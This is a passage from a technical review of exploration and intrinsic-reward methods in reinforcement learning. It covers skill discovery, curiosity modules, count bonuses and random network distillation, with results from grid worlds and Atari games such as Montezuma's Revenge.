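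The study is good evidence that learning distinguishable skills is a poor way to explore for a single sparse reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of environment size, because agents with symbolic input faced a 16 × 16 version of the locked-door world while those with image input faced an 8 × 8 version, so input type and grid size changed together. The training budget also put DIAYN at a disadvantage, because only one task followed 25 million steps of practice.

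### Skills that go farther or are harder to perform

Later methods try to give agents a reason to move beyond easy poses. Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), the method that Park and colleagues propose, builds on an earlier method called LSD. In both, the label z is a direction in an abstract space, and a learned function φ places each state somewhere in that space. The agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

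r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is larger when the agent moves farther in the chosen direction. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the agent can't collect reward by going back and forth.

The agent could still inflate its reward by learning a φ that places all states far apart. To prevent this, the method uses another measure of distance to cap how far apart two states can be in the abstract space. LSD uses ordinary distance, so a robot can earn a high reward by waving its arm without touching an object. CSD uses −log p(s′|s), where p(s′|s) is the probability of the transition under the agent's current skills. A transition with probability 0.5 has a distance of 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has a distance of 6.9. Sliding open a cabinet is rare at first, so it can earn a high reward. Once the robot can do it reliably, the distance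 shrinks, and something harder becomes more rewarding.

Park and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Each method learned 16 skills over 40,000 episodes with no information about the tasks. The researchers then ran 50 randomly chosen skills and counted the tasks that at least one run completed. CSD averaged about 10 of the 13 tasks, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS, another method based on mutual information. During CSD's training, the robot learned to slide the cabinet open, then lift the kettle, and later open the microwave.

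In three other environments with an arm and a single object, only CSD learned to move the object in all of them. The older methods mostly needed a hint, with the classifier seeing only the object's coordinates. These results are the best evidence here that skills learned without a task need not be mostly useless. But "hard to control" is only a proxy for "useful". It works well in a kitchen where most of the things that are hard to move are also things people care about, but might work less well in a workshop full of difficult but irrelevant machinery. Park and colleagues didn't test CSD with camera images, and they note that it may miss skills that involve slow movement.

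Xiao and colleagues describe a related method, METRA, which measures the distance between two states by how long it takes to get from one to the other, and encourages skills to cover as much of the resulting space as possible. Reaching another room then counts for more than bending a joint, because it takes longer.

Xiao and colleagues' method, SD3, rewards a skill for visiting states that other skills rarely visit. They acknowledge that this reward alone could lead each skill to stay in a different single state, so they add a novelty bonus calculated separately for each skill. In a small environment, the bonus behaves roughly like 1/N for a state that the skill has visited N times. Skills first move apart, then expand into new states until they overlap, and then move apart again.

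The comparison ran each of 13 algorithms with ten random seeds on the exact-measurement version of the 2021 benchmark. The table gives the average over each robot's four tasks. Random network distillation gives the agent a novelty bonus based on how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network, and doesn't learn separate skills.

| Pretraining | Walker | Four-legged robot | Arm |
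|---|---|---|---|
| None | 628 | 254 | 100 |
| DIAYN | 446 | 517 | 18 |
| CSD | 720 | 350 | 115 |
| METRA | 652 | 353 | 143 |
| SD3 | 723 | 687 | 149 |
| Random network distillation | 648 | 605 | 100 |

The newer methods avoid the drop in performance that DIAYN caused on the walker and the arm. But on the four-legged robot, CSD, METRA and no pretraining all did worse than DIAYN, and random network distillation beat every skill method except SD3. One possible explanation is that 100,000 steps are too few to learn to control four legs from scratch, so almost any varied practice helps, with or without separate skills.

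One excellent skill among many poor ones also does little to raise the score on this test. Xiao and colleagues followed the benchmark's rules and picked a skill at random for further training, whereas the original DIAYN study picked the best one. A set with one useful skill in ten would therefore look much worse in their test than in the DIAYN study. The argument that these skills are useless matters most when trying every skill takes a lot of time or computation.

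SD3 scored only slightly higher than the closest competing methods. On a combined score that ignores the best and worst quarters of the results, it reached 77.4 percent, and a method called CIC reached 75.2 percent. With random noise added during pretraining, SD3 kept about 86 percent of its normal performance on the walker and the four-legged robot, while CIC kept about 72 percent. The robots and tasks stayed the same, so this experiment tests the effect of noise directly, but it compares only two methods.

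### When many tasks follow

Defenders of broad pretraining can reply that a single task is the wrong test, because many later tasks can reuse the same practice, as in the proofs about preparing for every reward. With only one task, a designer would do better to train on it directly. On the benchmark, 2 million steps of direct training define a score of 100 percent, while agents that use those steps for pretraining reach 70 percent at best.

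With four tasks, pretraining takes 2.4 million steps in total, 2 million for practice and 100,000 for each task. Training on each task separately for 2 million steps would take 8 million. The fair comparison, however, is with agents that use the same 2.4 million steps to train from scratch, 600,000 on each task. Laskin and colleagues compare pretraining only with agents that trained for 100,000 or 2 million steps. If practice takes almost no resources but rewards are hard to provide, for instance because a person has to judge each attempt, only the 100,000 steps with a reward for each task would count.

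The strongest recent claim for broad pretraining comes from Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, who trained agents on goals they set for themselves. The method, called ULEE, gives the agent several episodes to work on each goal and ignores the early ones when measuring difficulty:

difficulty = 1 − success rate over the last K episodes

If the agent fails to reach a goal in two of its last five episodes, the goal's difficulty is 0.4. A second policy earns reward for finding difficult goals, and the agent then practises those of medium difficulty. This teaches the agent to explore and adapt over several attempts, which may be more useful for an unfamiliar task than a fixed set of behaviours.

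The test environments were 13 × 13 grids with four or six rooms, and the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch. Pappalardo used collections of a million combinations each of goals, rules and objects, and set aside 100,000 from each collection for evaluation. He reports that ULEE beat training from scratch and pretraining with DIAYN, and that it kept its advantage with new goals, rules and room layouts.

Kayal and colleagues also used partially observed grids, but found that skill pretraining made agents worse. The studies differ in the number of later tasks, but ULEE also uses goals instead of arbitrary labels and trains the agent to adapt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DIAYN would have helped if there had been more later tasks.

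Like most methods in which an agent practises reaching goals, ULEE needs a person to define what counts as a goal. During pretraining, the part of the system that sets goals can see the whole grid, and by default it defines a goal by how many objects of each kind are present. A household robot with goals of this kind wouldn't waste time rearranging lamps, but it also wouldn't learn to put a cup in the sink, because the house would contain the same objects afterwards. The hints in the ant and robot-arm experiments similarly specified which differences mattered. A language model could supply such hints instead of a person, but the agent would then no longer be learning from diversity alone.

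## Controlled experiments in small simulated worlds

In a small simulated world, a researcher can change one thing, such as the number of rooms or the formula for the intrinsic reward, and keep nearly everything else the same. This makes it easier to find out why the reward fails. In one such experiment, a widely used curiosity reward helped in worlds of three and four rooms but made almost no difference in a world of six. A different reward, computed from the same networks, still worked with six rooms.

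### Two early demonstrations

In 2004, Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez put an agent in a simulated playroom, a small grid with toys and switches. The agent received an internal reward for unexpected events, such as a light coming on. It practised causing these events until it could predict them, and kept the resulting behaviours as skills. When a later task required several of these skills in a row, the agent learned it faster than one that had only the task's external reward.

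In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner described a playground where a physical robot was rewarded for learning progress instead of surprise. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi explain in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) that the method divides the robot's possible experiences into regions and estimates how fast the prediction error is falling in each. The robot moved roughly from easier to harder activities, because an activity stopped earning reward once the robot's predictions about it stopped improving.

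These experiments showed that an agent can organise its own practice and that this practice can be useful. But the researchers had chosen the toys, so much of what the agents could learn was something a person might already want them to learn. Neither experiment tested whether the benefit would hold in a larger world.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in 2017. It rewards prediction error, but not error in predicting raw images. A robot that had to predict every pixel would earn reward for failing to forecast the leaves on a tree outside the window. ICM instead predicts *features*, a short list of numbers that a network extracts from each image. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe its three parts:

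1. The *encoder* φ turns each observation s into features φ(s).
2. The *inverse model* receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them.
3. The *forward model* f receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's error:

r_int = ½ ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

If the forward model predicts values of (0.2, 0.5) for two features and the encoder then produces (0.6, 0.8), the reward is ½ × (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.125.

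The inverse model trains the encoder to represent whatever helps identify the last action, such as the position of the robot's gripper. The leaves don't help, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep information about them. The inverse model also prevents the encoder from outputting zeros for every image. An encoder trained only to make the forward model accurate could do that, and the prediction error would vanish without the agent learning anything.

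This filter removes things the agent can't affect, but it may keep things the agent can affect and can't predict. If the robot has a remote control, a change of picture on the television helps identify the button press, so the encoder may well represent the picture. The forward model will then continually fail to predict it.

### From two rooms to six

Blad and colleagues tested ICM in MultiRoom, a family of MiniGrid worlds where closed doors connect a chain of rooms. The agent can turn left or right, move forward and open doors. It sees only a small area in front of it and earns a single reward for reaching a goal in the last room.

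The researchers compared three agents, all of which used the standard algorithm PPO. One had no bonus and one had ICM. The third had the same ICM networks, trained the same way, but calculated its bonus from them using gradient-momentum coupling (GMC). Each agent trained with 50 random seeds in each world.

| Rooms | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300,000 | ICM ended slightly below PPO without a bonus |
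| 3 | 2 million | ICM helped, and GMC helped more |
| 4 | 4 million | ICM helped, and GMC helped more |
| 6 | 20 million | ICM had almost no advantage over PPO, while the GMC agent still solved the task |

The six-room result is strong evidence that the failure came from how ICM turned its encoder and prediction models into a reward, because the GMC agent had the same models. Intrinsic reward itself could still work in an environment of this size.

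Blad and colleagues trace the problem to turning, which reveals part of the room that was out of view. The forward model has only the last view and the action, so it can't predict what will appear, however long it trains. The cause is missing information, as when someone moves the robot's cup while the robot is in another room, but the effect is the same as with a noisy television, because the agent can keep earning reward by turning on the spot.

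ICM's inverse model may make this worse. Turns are among the easiest actions to identify from two successive views, because the whole visible layout shifts. For the inverse model to identify them, the encoder has to represent that layout, which the forward model can't predict after a turn.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In all four worlds, the ICM agent got a larger share of its intrinsic reward from turning than the GMC agent did, and it turned more and moved forward less. The difference did not shrink with training, although it would have if the forward model had been learning to predict the new views. It was largest with six rooms, where the ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps turning.

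This part of the evidence is less direct than the swap of reward formulas. A stricter test would give the forward model a memory of earlier views, or let the agent see the whole room, and check whether ICM recovered. The two bonuses may also have differed in strength, because both agents multiplied their intrinsic reward by 0.0005 even though a prediction error and a GMC score are different quantities.

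The sweep changed several things besides the number of rooms. With more rooms, the route to the goal is longer and the reward is harder to find by chance. The researchers gave agents more training in larger worlds, with 67 times as many steps for six rooms as for two. The maximum room size rose from 4 cells with two rooms to 5 with three or four, and to MiniGrid's larger default with six. The agent's field of view stayed the same.

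The sweep therefore can't show which aspect of size matters most. One plausible candidate is the time before the first success. In a two-room world, the agent soon finds the goal by chance, and the task reward then gives it an incentive to stop turning. With six rooms, it may spend millions of steps with only the bonus to guide it, so a flaw in the bonus can harm learning for much longer.

### How the modified reward works

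GMC relies on how neural networks learn. A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. For each example, the training algorithm computes a *gradient*, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. *Momentum* is a running average of recent gradients. A parameter's momentum grows if many examples push it in the same direction, whereas pushes in random directions mostly cancel.

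GMC compares the gradient from a new example with this average:

r_int = (1/√d) · Σ |gᵢ · mᵢ / sᵢ|

Here d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the new gradient for parameter i, and mᵢ is its momentum before the new example. The scale sᵢ keeps parameters with very large gradients from dominating the sum.

Suppose learning about a drawer always pushes one parameter by 1 in the same direction, while a television pushes another by 1 in a random direction each time. The average for the first parameter approaches 1, so with a scale of 1 the drawer contributes about 1 × 1 = 1 to the sum. The average for the second stays near 0, so the television contributes almost nothing. Once the network can predict the drawer, the gradient from the drawer shrinks and it stops producing reward too.

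In a real network, many experiences share the same parameters. A noisy example can still earn a score if it affects parameters that other experiences are changing, so the method reduces the agent's attraction to noise but does not eliminate it.

Blad and colleagues checked this in a simpler experiment with no movement. At each step, the agent chose one of four groups of images, and a network tried to predict the label. In one group, the label was always the same. In the others, the environment drew it at random from two, three or four possibilities, so even the best guess would be wrong 50, 67 or 75 percent of the time. An agent rewarded for prediction error mostly chose the noisiest group. The GMC agent divided its choices almost evenly among the four groups.

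The researchers added up the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, over all of training. With colour photographs, this total was 23 percent higher for the prediction-error agent than for an agent choosing at random, and 1 percent lower for the GMC agent than for the random one.

When each image instead had a fixed label that the network could memorise, prediction error did slightly better than GMC on both photographs and handwritten digits. GMC tended to start with the groups on which the network was improving fastest, while prediction error led the agent to the hardest groups first. GMC therefore seems to help by resisting noise rather than by speeding up learning when there is no noise.

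Hou and colleagues pursue the same aim by measuring progress in the predictions themselves. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been on average. The reward is the difference between that expected error and the current one:

r_int = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

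The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observation. If updating the model cuts the error for a drawer from 0.25 to 0.05, the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.05, or about 1.61. For the randomly flickering television, the error of the best forecast stays at 0.25, so the reward is zero.

The error model is needed because, as Hou and colleagues prove, comparison with a single earlier version of the dynamics model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. With the average, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and it is zero when the agent has learned nothing. The proof assumes simple, bell-shaped noise. It also sets only a minimum for the reward, so one experience could earn more than another and still be less informative.

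Hou and colleagues report that their agent, which took camera images as input, explored more of a 3D maze than agents using competing methods. Blad and colleagues expect the method to help in MultiRoom too, but they left it out of their comparison because it adds a second network.

### Longer tasks with nothing hidden

Testing bonuses in a world where the agent always knows its exact location can show whether they fail in larger worlds only because of hidden views. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, tested several bonuses in such a world, called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at every step, moving left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner and receives a small penalty for each move to the right. The action that moves it right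 varies from row to row.

As with the combination lock, random play succeeds only about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about once in a billion when N is 30. The researchers gave every agent 100,000 episodes and used five random seeds. The table shows their results with A2C, a standard learning algorithm. The best possible return is 0.99.

| Grid | No bonus | Count bonus | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
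| 14 × 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 20 × 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 30 × 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Both bonuses made a very large difference on medium-sized grids and almost none on the largest. Partial observation can't explain the decline, since the agent saw its exact position throughout. A simple lack of experience can't explain it either, because the largest grid has only 900 cells, and an agent that planned how to reach unvisited cells could cover all the reachable ones in well under 1,000 episodes.

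The agent in this experiment used a neural network to learn, without planning, from a reward that kept changing as the counts rose. The decline therefore probably reflects how hard it is for such an agent to learn from a bonus that shrinks while the path to it gets longer.

These scores are averages over the whole of training, so a low score may indicate slow or unstable learning rather than failure. Scores also didn't always fall as the grid grew. With PPO, the count bonus scored 0.84 on the smallest grid, 0.17 on the 24 × 24 grid and 0.20 on the largest.

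Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, found a similar contrast in a partially observed world. Their agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an 8 × 8 grid and in a 16 × 16 grid with the same rules. Each agent trained ten times in each grid, for about 20 million steps per run. In the small grid, the agent without a bonus failed in two of its ten runs, and the agent with ICM learned faster and more reliably. In the large grid, neither of these agents learned the task in any run, while an agent with a count bonus learned it in four of its ten runs.

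The two grids contain the same objects, and the agent sees a 7 × 7 patch in both, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between a grid world and a video game. But the patch covers most of the small grid and much less of the large one, so the grids differ in how much of the world the agent can see at once as well as in size.

### When exploration gets in the way

A longer task doesn't always make bonuses less useful. Schäfer and colleagues also built a world called Hallway, where the agent must walk to a goal and stay there. It earns a reward of 1 for arriving and another 1 for every ten steps it remains. A bonus for visiting new places can help the agent reach the goal, but also gives it a reason to leave.

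With the goal ten cells down the hallway, A2C averaged 0.67 without a bonus, 0.85 with a count bonus and 0.62 with ICM. With the goal 30 cells away, it averaged 0.28 without a bonus, −0.33 with the count bonus and 1.16 with ICM. The count bonus therefore helped in the short hallway and hurt in the long one, while ICM did the reverse, although the ICM results varied a lot.

The weight of the bonus mattered at least as much. In a Hallway with ten cells on either side of the goal, the researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100. Agents learned little when the weight was very small or very large, and even modest changes could determine whether they learned at all. An experimenter who uses the same weight in a small world and a large one may therefore be measuring the effect of a badly chosen weight instead of the effect of size.

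Schäfer and colleagues tried to avoid this conflict by training two policies. One explores with the bonus, and the other learns only from the task reward, using the experience the first collects. This made performance less sensitive to the weight but did not remove the effect of size. On the largest DeepSea grid, no version of the method averaged more than 0.10.

Nguyen and Nguyen instead let the weight vary from state to state. They train a small network to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that the agent later collects, so the bonus becomes larger in states from which exploration has led to reward. In several MiniGrid worlds, they report faster and more stable learning than with a fixed weight. However, until the agent finds its first reward, all the returns are zero, so the network has nothing to correlate the bonus with and can't guide the agent to that reward.

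A bonus may also change how an agent behaves after it has learned the task. To measure this, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues ran trained agents for 5,000 steps and compared how often they visited each cell with the visits of an agent trained without a bonus:

divergence = (1/5,000) · Σ |visits with bonus − visits without bonus|

The score ranges from 0, if the two agents spent the same time in every cell, to 2, if they never visited the same cell. In a world of four connected rooms, agents with bonuses scored between 0.62 and 0.84. ICM scored 0.76, which means the two agents spent about 38 percent of their time in different places. Agents with any of the three plain bonuses also earned lower returns in that world than agents without one, and they covered no more ground.

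But divergence can be harmless. In an empty room, many routes to the goal are equally short, so two perfect agents may take different ones. The researchers also tested Generalized Reward Matching, which adjusts any bonus so that the best policy for the task stays the best. In the empty room, this adjustment raised the count agent's divergence from 0.42 to 0.79 without lowering its returns.

### Different layouts of the same size

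Two worlds with the same number of states can pose quite different problems. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues wrote a program that generates mazes of corridors and rooms, and used it mainly to make worlds of 100 states. Some had a *sink*, a room easy to enter by accident from many other places. The starting point of a video game is a sink if every death sends the player back to it. Other worlds had a *source*, which is a room with direct exits to many distant places, and others had a room where actions had random results.

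Simulated agents explored these worlds with six intrinsic rewards and no task. Each agent kept a table of how often every action had led to every state, and used it to plan. The researchers then scored how many states the agents found, how accurate their tables were, and how evenly they spread their visits.

None of the three rewards was best in every maze. In mazes without special rooms, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain found new states about equally fast. In mazes with a sink, novelty worked best for finding states, because the other two rewards led agents to try every untested action, and many of those actions dropped them back into the sink. In mazes with a source, novelty was a poor way to build an accurate table, because it discouraged agents from returning to a familiar room with many untried exits. Agents seeking surprise tended to stay in rooms with random results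 after they had learned what they could there.

The researchers also varied how much a maze branched, again with 100 states. Novelty was among the best rewards for finding states and building an accurate table when the states formed a single line, but among the worst when they formed a branching tree. An agent rewarded for novelty may choose an action that leads to a rarely visited state over one it has never tried, and so miss a parallel branch.

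The layout of the environment may also help explain why experiments point to different motives in people. Gruaz and colleagues note that an earlier study, which found novelty to be the main driver of human exploration, used a layout much like the single line. They suggest repeating the study with a branching layout.

Across 135 more types of maze, an equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures. This is encouraging for a designer who doesn't know the layout in advance. But the agents could recognise every state exactly and recalculate their plans as they went, which an agent with a camera can't do.

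### When a bonus has nothing to add

Whether a bonus helps also depends on what the agent already learns from the task reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) show that the usual labels "sparse" and "dense", which describe how often a reward arrives, can be misleading. In one of their worlds, MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends, so an agent that remembers its mistakes can get a little farther each time.

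The researchers kept the world the same and changed only the reward. The *sparse* version gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The *penalty* version also subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path. The *aligned* version gave 0.1 for each new step forward along the path, and the *distractor* version gave a tiny reward for returning to familiar cells. The researchers tested two intrinsic bonuses separately. E3B rewards observations unlike others from the same episode, and NovelD rewards the first move in an episode from a familiar place to a less familiar one. The table gives the success rate of agents using RetNet, a type of memory network, averaged over ten seeds.

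| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Penalty | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Aligned | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Distractor | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With the aligned reward, the agent did well without a bonus. Adding E3B made it perform worse, and adding NovelD made little difference. The distractor reward was also frequent, but the agent learned nothing about the path from it, and both bonuses helped as much as before. A dense reward therefore replaces a bonus only if it directs the agent to what the task requires.

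The penalty had the largest effect. It didn't change the best policy, since an agent that knew the path would never step off it. But agents without a bonus learned to avoid the penalty by staying in cells they knew to be safe, and none of them reached the goal. Both bonuses stopped this behavior. NovelD did so even though its bonus per step was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so the bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty to get agents to explore.

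Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove that if a reward meets two conditions, the short-sighted policy of always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, so exploration cannot improve on it. The first condition is that any finite-state device that reproduces the expected return must also keep track of everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the next observation and reward. MysteryPath's sparse reward does not meet this condition, because a device that only outputs 1 at the goal reproduces the return without storing the path. The second condition is that no potential-based shaping can improve the short-sighted policy.

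The theorem is about planning and assumes that the agent already knows which action has the highest expected immediate reward. A learning agent has to find this out by trying actions, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a bonus could speed up learning. The evidence that a bonus can be redundant or harmful during learning comes from the experiments with the aligned reward.

The benefit also depended on the agent's memory. With the sparse reward, E3B raised success from 0.17 to 0.63 for one memory network, but only from 0.14 to 0.18 for a GRU, an older design. For an agent without memory, success fell from 0.06 to zero. The bonus led all these agents to explore, but an agent that can't remember where it fell off the path gains little from falling again. A researcher who saw only the GRU results might blame the bonus for a failure of memory. This mistake is also easy to make in a large game,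 where an agent has much more to remember.

### Learnable but irrelevant

Experiments in small worlds are better for identifying why an agent fails than for estimating how much each cause matters elsewhere. ICM failed in six rooms because the agent turned on the spot, and an agent can do the same in any game with a first-person view. But large games also contain things that MultiRoom lacks, so removing unpredictable views from the reward may leave most of their difficulty in place.

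The main thing missing from MultiRoom is irrelevant things to learn. Its rooms form a chain, so an agent that keeps moving into unfamiliar rooms is also moving towards the goal. If every room had three doors leading onward instead of one, the goal could still be in the sixth room along some route, but there would be 3⁵ = 243 possible sixth rooms and 364 rooms in total. The shortest route to the goal would be the same length. An agent that learned equally well from every room would have no reason to prefer that route, and on average it would enter about half of the 243 rooms before finding the goal.

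GMC would not solve this problem. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate learning that helps with the task from learning that doesn't, and they consider this a limit of reward-free curiosity in general.

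## Results on Atari games and their re-tests

From about 2016, researchers tested intrinsic rewards mainly on video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play about 60 of these games by seeing the screen and choosing joystick actions. On Montezuma's Revenge, the most notorious of the games, novelty bonuses raised scores from almost nothing to above the human average. Researchers later compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. The bonuses still helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on most other games they did no better than having the agent occasionally act at random.

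### Why random play fails at Montezuma's Revenge

The player guides a character through rooms full of ladders, ropes and deadly skulls, and the first level has 24 rooms. The first task is to fetch a key, which takes about 70 decisions according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). Burda and colleagues report that a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. A combination lock with 70 positions would be far harder to open by random play, taking about 10²¹ attempts.

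A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, because each action lasts four frames. A random player would therefore pick up the key perhaps 150 times and leave the first room perhaps 15 times. To earn more points, it would have to survive the next room, and usually the one after that. An agent that learns well from its rare successes can get a little further. Several agents without any special exploration method reached about 2,500 points, so Burda and colleagues caution that earlier failures were not necessarily failures of exploration.

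### Pseudo-counts

Because the exact same screen rarely appears twice, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the plain visit count with an estimate that similar screens share. They used a *density model*, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has trained on. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after one round of training on it. If the agent had seen the screen N̂ times among n̂ screens, ordinary counting would give

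ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the probability of a screen rises from 0.020 to 0.030. Its pseudo-count is 0.020 × 0.970 / 0.010, or about 1.9. If the probability of a familiar screen rises only from 0.2000 to 0.2008, its pseudo-count is about 200. The agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, which gives about 0.036 for the first screen and 0.0035 for the second. This is the count bonus from the combination lock, with an estimate in place of the true count.

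Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-count in Freeway, a game where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true count. It was only a fraction of the true count, but it was correctly lower for the crossing than for the starting position.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. The researchers also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested it on 60 games. The agent failed to score at least 50 percent more than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

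The density model was very simple. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) estimated the probabilities with neural networks instead, to test how much a better model would improve exploration. The later re-test found little difference between the two models on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues did without probabilities altogether. Their 2018 method, random network distillation, measures novelty by how badly one neural network imitates another:

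1. A *target* network turns the current screen into a list of numbers. Its parameters are random and never change, so the same screen always produces the same list.
2. A *predictor* network receives the same screen and tries to produce the same list.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two lists, rescaled to keep its size steady during training.
4. The predictor trains on the screens the agent has visited, which reduces the difference for those screens and similar ones.

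In symbols, with f for the target and f̂ for the predictor,

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

If the target's output for a new room is (0.6, −0.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, 0.2), the bonus before rescaling is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. After many visits, the predictor's output might be (0.55, −0.15), and the bonus would fall to 0.005. The target's outputs are arbitrary numbers, used only to give the predictor something to learn about each screen.

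The method avoids one form of the noisy-TV problem because it doesn't predict what happens next. The target's output depends only on the current screen, so the predictor could in principle learn it perfectly. An agent watching coin flips would soon stop earning a bonus because both sides would become familiar, but it could still earn one by watching a television that kept showing new pictures.

If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, new screens would earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of the second digit fell as it trained on more examples of that digit, so the error behaved roughly like a measure of unfamiliarity. The problem may still arise over a long training run, however. *Self-supervised network distillation*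 (2023) lists the fading of the bonus as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, along with its dependence on how researchers initialise the random network. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) proposes drawing the target's output from a probability distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

Besides the bonus, the full system kept separate estimates of future novelty and future points, and looked further ahead for points. The novelty estimate continued past the end of a game, because otherwise the prospect of losing all future bonuses could make the agent too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. The points estimate stopped at the end of the game, so that the agent couldn't gain by collecting an easy reward and restarting. Most experiments used 128 copies of the game in parallel and 1.97 billion frames.

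The table shows average final scores on six games with sparse rewards. The prediction-error agent had the same set-up as the distillation agent, except that its predictor forecast the target's output for the next screen.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
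| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Distillation made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. The prediction-error agent's low score on Montezuma's Revenge is a real case of the noisy-TV problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of buttons, the researchers used *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. An agent standing at the edge of a room therefore can't predict whether its next step will take it across. The prediction-error agent kept going back and forth between two rooms.

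The best distillation agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The player must therefore leave at least two of the other four doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. They concluded that the novelty reward handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that stretch over many rooms. The number of rooms was not the main obstacle here, since the agents had seen almost all of them.

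### Fifty-four environments without a score

In the *Large-Scale Study*, also from 2018, Burda and colleagues removed the task reward. Their agents played 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of the nine-room maze. In the main experiments, the only reward was the error in predicting features of the next screen. The researchers hid the end-of-game signal and used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

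They compared four ways of describing the screen to the prediction model:

- *Raw pixels* worked poorly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors.
- *Features from an autoencoder*, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, worked fairly well but were somewhat unstable.
- *Random features*, from a network that never trains, beat a random player's score in 70 percent of the Atari games.
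- *Inverse-dynamics features*, the kind that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) uses, beat a random player's score in 75 percent.

Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in only 55 percent of the games. Random features have the advantage of never changing, which gives the prediction model a fixed target, but they may keep enough information only because Atari screens are simple. When agents moved from the first level of Super Mario Bros. to a level with a night-time colour scheme, earlier training helped those with inverse-dynamics features but not those with random ones.

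Random play is a weak baseline, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey a curious agent could do even worse. In other cases, the researchers say, curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. The strongest result was in Super Mario Bros., where an agent trained with 2,048 copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a curiosity reward to the game score in five games with sparse rewards. The average score rose in four of them, but the evidence is weak because each game had only three runs. In Venture, the average rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as would happen if one run scored and the other two got nothing.

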